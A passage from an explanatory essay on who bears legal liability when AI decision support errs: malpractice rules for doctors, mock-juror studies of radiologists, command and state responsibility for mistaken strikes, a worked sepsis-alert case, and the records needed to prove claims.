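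The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The withdrawal matters less for decision support than it might seem. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm that followed from a person's own assessment when AI had only provided advice. The Commission assumed such harm was easy to trace to a human act. The experiments with doctors and the SCHUFA ruling cast doubt on that assumption, because the advice may have determined what the person did.

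### The doctor who follows or rejects advice

Claims against doctors usually depend on fault. The patient has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the injury. In a 2019 article, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this standard means for a doctor who receives advice from AI:

| Advice from AI | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it and does the opposite |
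|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

The law therefore protects standard care, whether or not the AI was right. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes good advice about unusual patients. But the standard can change, and once most competent doctors use a program, failing to consult it could be negligent.

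Jurors may not apply the standard so consistently. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in 2021 with about 2,000 American adults. Doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected AI advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection.

A later experiment concerned missed diagnoses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to different information about AI. The share who sided with the patient was roughly as follows:

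| What mock jurors learned about AI | Brain bleed | Chest abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors were more likely to side with the patient when they could compare it with a correct answer from a machine. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving jurors the AI's error rates reduced this effect. In the brain case, the share siding with the patient fell from about 73 to 49 per cent when jurors learned that half of the AI's findings were false alarms. The false alarm rate is relevant because a radiologist who has dismissed many false alarms has some reason to doubt the next alarm.

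A follow-up experiment varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old patient. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), AI had flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75 per cent of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had read it twice. If the researchers split the participants evenly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

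The second reading did not help this patient, so the jurors were rewarding evidence of effort. That is reasonable if rereading usually catches mistakes, but a hospital could also require a quick second look mainly to protect itself in court. These experiments are good evidence that information about AI affects blame, but weaker evidence of real verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Colombia has no juries in civil cases. Attitudes may also change; Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, notes in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI are evolving quickly.

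Fear of such verdicts could push doctors to act on every alarm, including the false ones.

### Commanders and states

In war, individual blame usually depends on what a person knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. An officer who attacks civilians because of an honest belief in a false recommendation would not normally be guilty of this crime. The case is harder if the officer deliberately ignored signs of error, and international courts have not settled how far recklessness is enough for guilt.

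Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not easily cover software mistakes. A program cannot commit a crime, so if the officer who relied on it did not commit one either, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander can be liable. Commanders could still face military discipline for introducing software they knew was unreliable, but a general statement that they remain accountable, such as the one in NSPM-11, does not create a new offence.

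In October 2015, for example, an American aircraft crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban. The attack killed 42 people. The military's investigation found human errors and equipment failures, and concluded that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, and nobody faced criminal charges.

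A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. It answers for what its armed forces do, including when they disobey orders, and must make reparation for violations of international law. This avoids much of the responsibility gap, because it doesn't matter whether the officer, the programmer or the commander was to blame. But the state must still have violated the law, and it can argue that a reasonable mistake isn't a violation. Victims also have few courts in which to sue a foreign government.

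States sometimes pay without accepting responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but did not admit liability. Families in Minab could receive a similar payment and still learn little about the strike. Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing part of this gap in responsibility with "war torts", which would require states to pay for certain serious injuries from autonomous weapons even without a war crime. States have little incentive to agree, because they would have to pay for their own lawful mistakes.

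### One missed diagnosis

A single case makes the medical rules easier to compare. Suppose a hospital in the EU installs the sepsis alert in February 2027. An update from the developer delays laboratory results, so the software raises no alarm for a patient with sepsis. The doctor notices a fever and falling blood pressure but waits because there is no alarm. Treatment starts six hours late, and the patient loses a leg. Care and lost earnings come to €900,000.

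The developer is liable if the faulty update made the product defective. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the software worked when the hospital bought it, because the developer controlled the update. The doctor's carelessness does not reduce the patient's claim.

**The doctor** is at fault if a competent colleague would have acted on the fever and blood pressure without an alarm. The lack of an alarm may make the mistake understandable, but it is a poor reason to ignore visible symptoms when the program misses one case in five.

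**The hospital** usually pays for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it installed the update without checking it or gave one doctor too many patients.

The patient must also show that the delay caused the loss of the leg. If 20 per cent of such patients lose a leg with prompt treatment and 50 per cent do after a six-hour delay, a rough estimate is:

*probability that the delay caused the loss = (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 60 per cent*

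That is enough for a court that asks whether the delay was more likely than not the cause. If the risk had risen only from 20 to 30 per cent, the probability that the delay was the cause would be 33 per cent and the claim could fail. French courts, among others, can instead award part of the loss for a missed chance of recovery.

Suppose that a court finds the developer 60 per cent responsible and the hospital, including its doctor, 40 per cent. The patient can claim the full €900,000 from either. If the developer pays, it can seek €360,000 from the hospital under national law, and if the developer is bankrupt, the hospital bears the whole cost. The result changes with the cause of the missed alarm and how visible the illness was:

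| What went wrong | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Faulty update, and the doctor ignored clear symptoms | The developer and the hospital |
| Faulty update, but a careful doctor would also have missed the illness | The developer |
| An ordinary miss within the stated accuracy, and the doctor ignored clear symptoms | The hospital |
| An ordinary miss, and a careful doctor would also have missed the illness | Nobody, so the patient bears the loss |

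Patients can be harmed when nobody did wrong, and this need not be rare. In the earlier example, even staff who judged every patient independently overlooked 40 people with sepsis. Some countries, such as New Zealand, help such patients by compensating many medical injuries without proof of fault.

The Colombian principle might also help them, because it creates a duty to answer for a system's results and the harm they cause, without mentioning fault. The patient could then claim from the developer or the hospital, and each would try to prove the other solely responsible. But if a court read the sentence about deployment literally, the hospital would pay even for harm caused by the faulty update.

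### The records that make an answer possible

None of these claims can succeed without evidence of what the software displayed and what the doctor did next. A useful record would contain:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The output as the person saw it, including the absence of an alarm | What the person had to go on |
| The software version, settings and input data | Whether a defect or a bad update caused the error |
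| The person's opinion before seeing the output | Whether the software changed the decision |
| The time spent and the number of other cases waiting | Whether independent judgement was possible |
| The decision, with the reason for following or overriding | Whether the person acted carefully |
| What happened to the patient or target | Whether the decision was right |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a chain from source data to decision and effect "decision–action lineage". Colombia already has part of the legal basis for it. Presidential Directive 03 of 2021, as summarised by Universidad de los Andes, requires national executive bodies to document decisions and manage risks in projects that use AI. PayTechLaw advises banks to record how much weight they gave a score compared with other evidence, and hospitals could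 do the same.

Records also have to last long enough to be used in a lawsuit. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. But the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could obey the AI Act and still leave the patient, the doctor and the developer unable to prove their cases. It would be safer to keep the logs for as long as someone can sue.

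A long record does not guarantee honest answers. A case can stay open on a screen while the doctor is away, and people who fear a lawsuit may paste the same reason into every file. Explaining the response to all 1,350 sepsis alarms would also take more than 22 hours, at one minute each.

Requiring a reason only when staff override the software would encourage the automation bias that the record should help to detect, because following the software would be easier than overriding it. Hospitals could instead require reasons for overrides and for a random sample of agreements. This would take less time than documenting everything, and staff would not know in advance which agreements they would have to explain.
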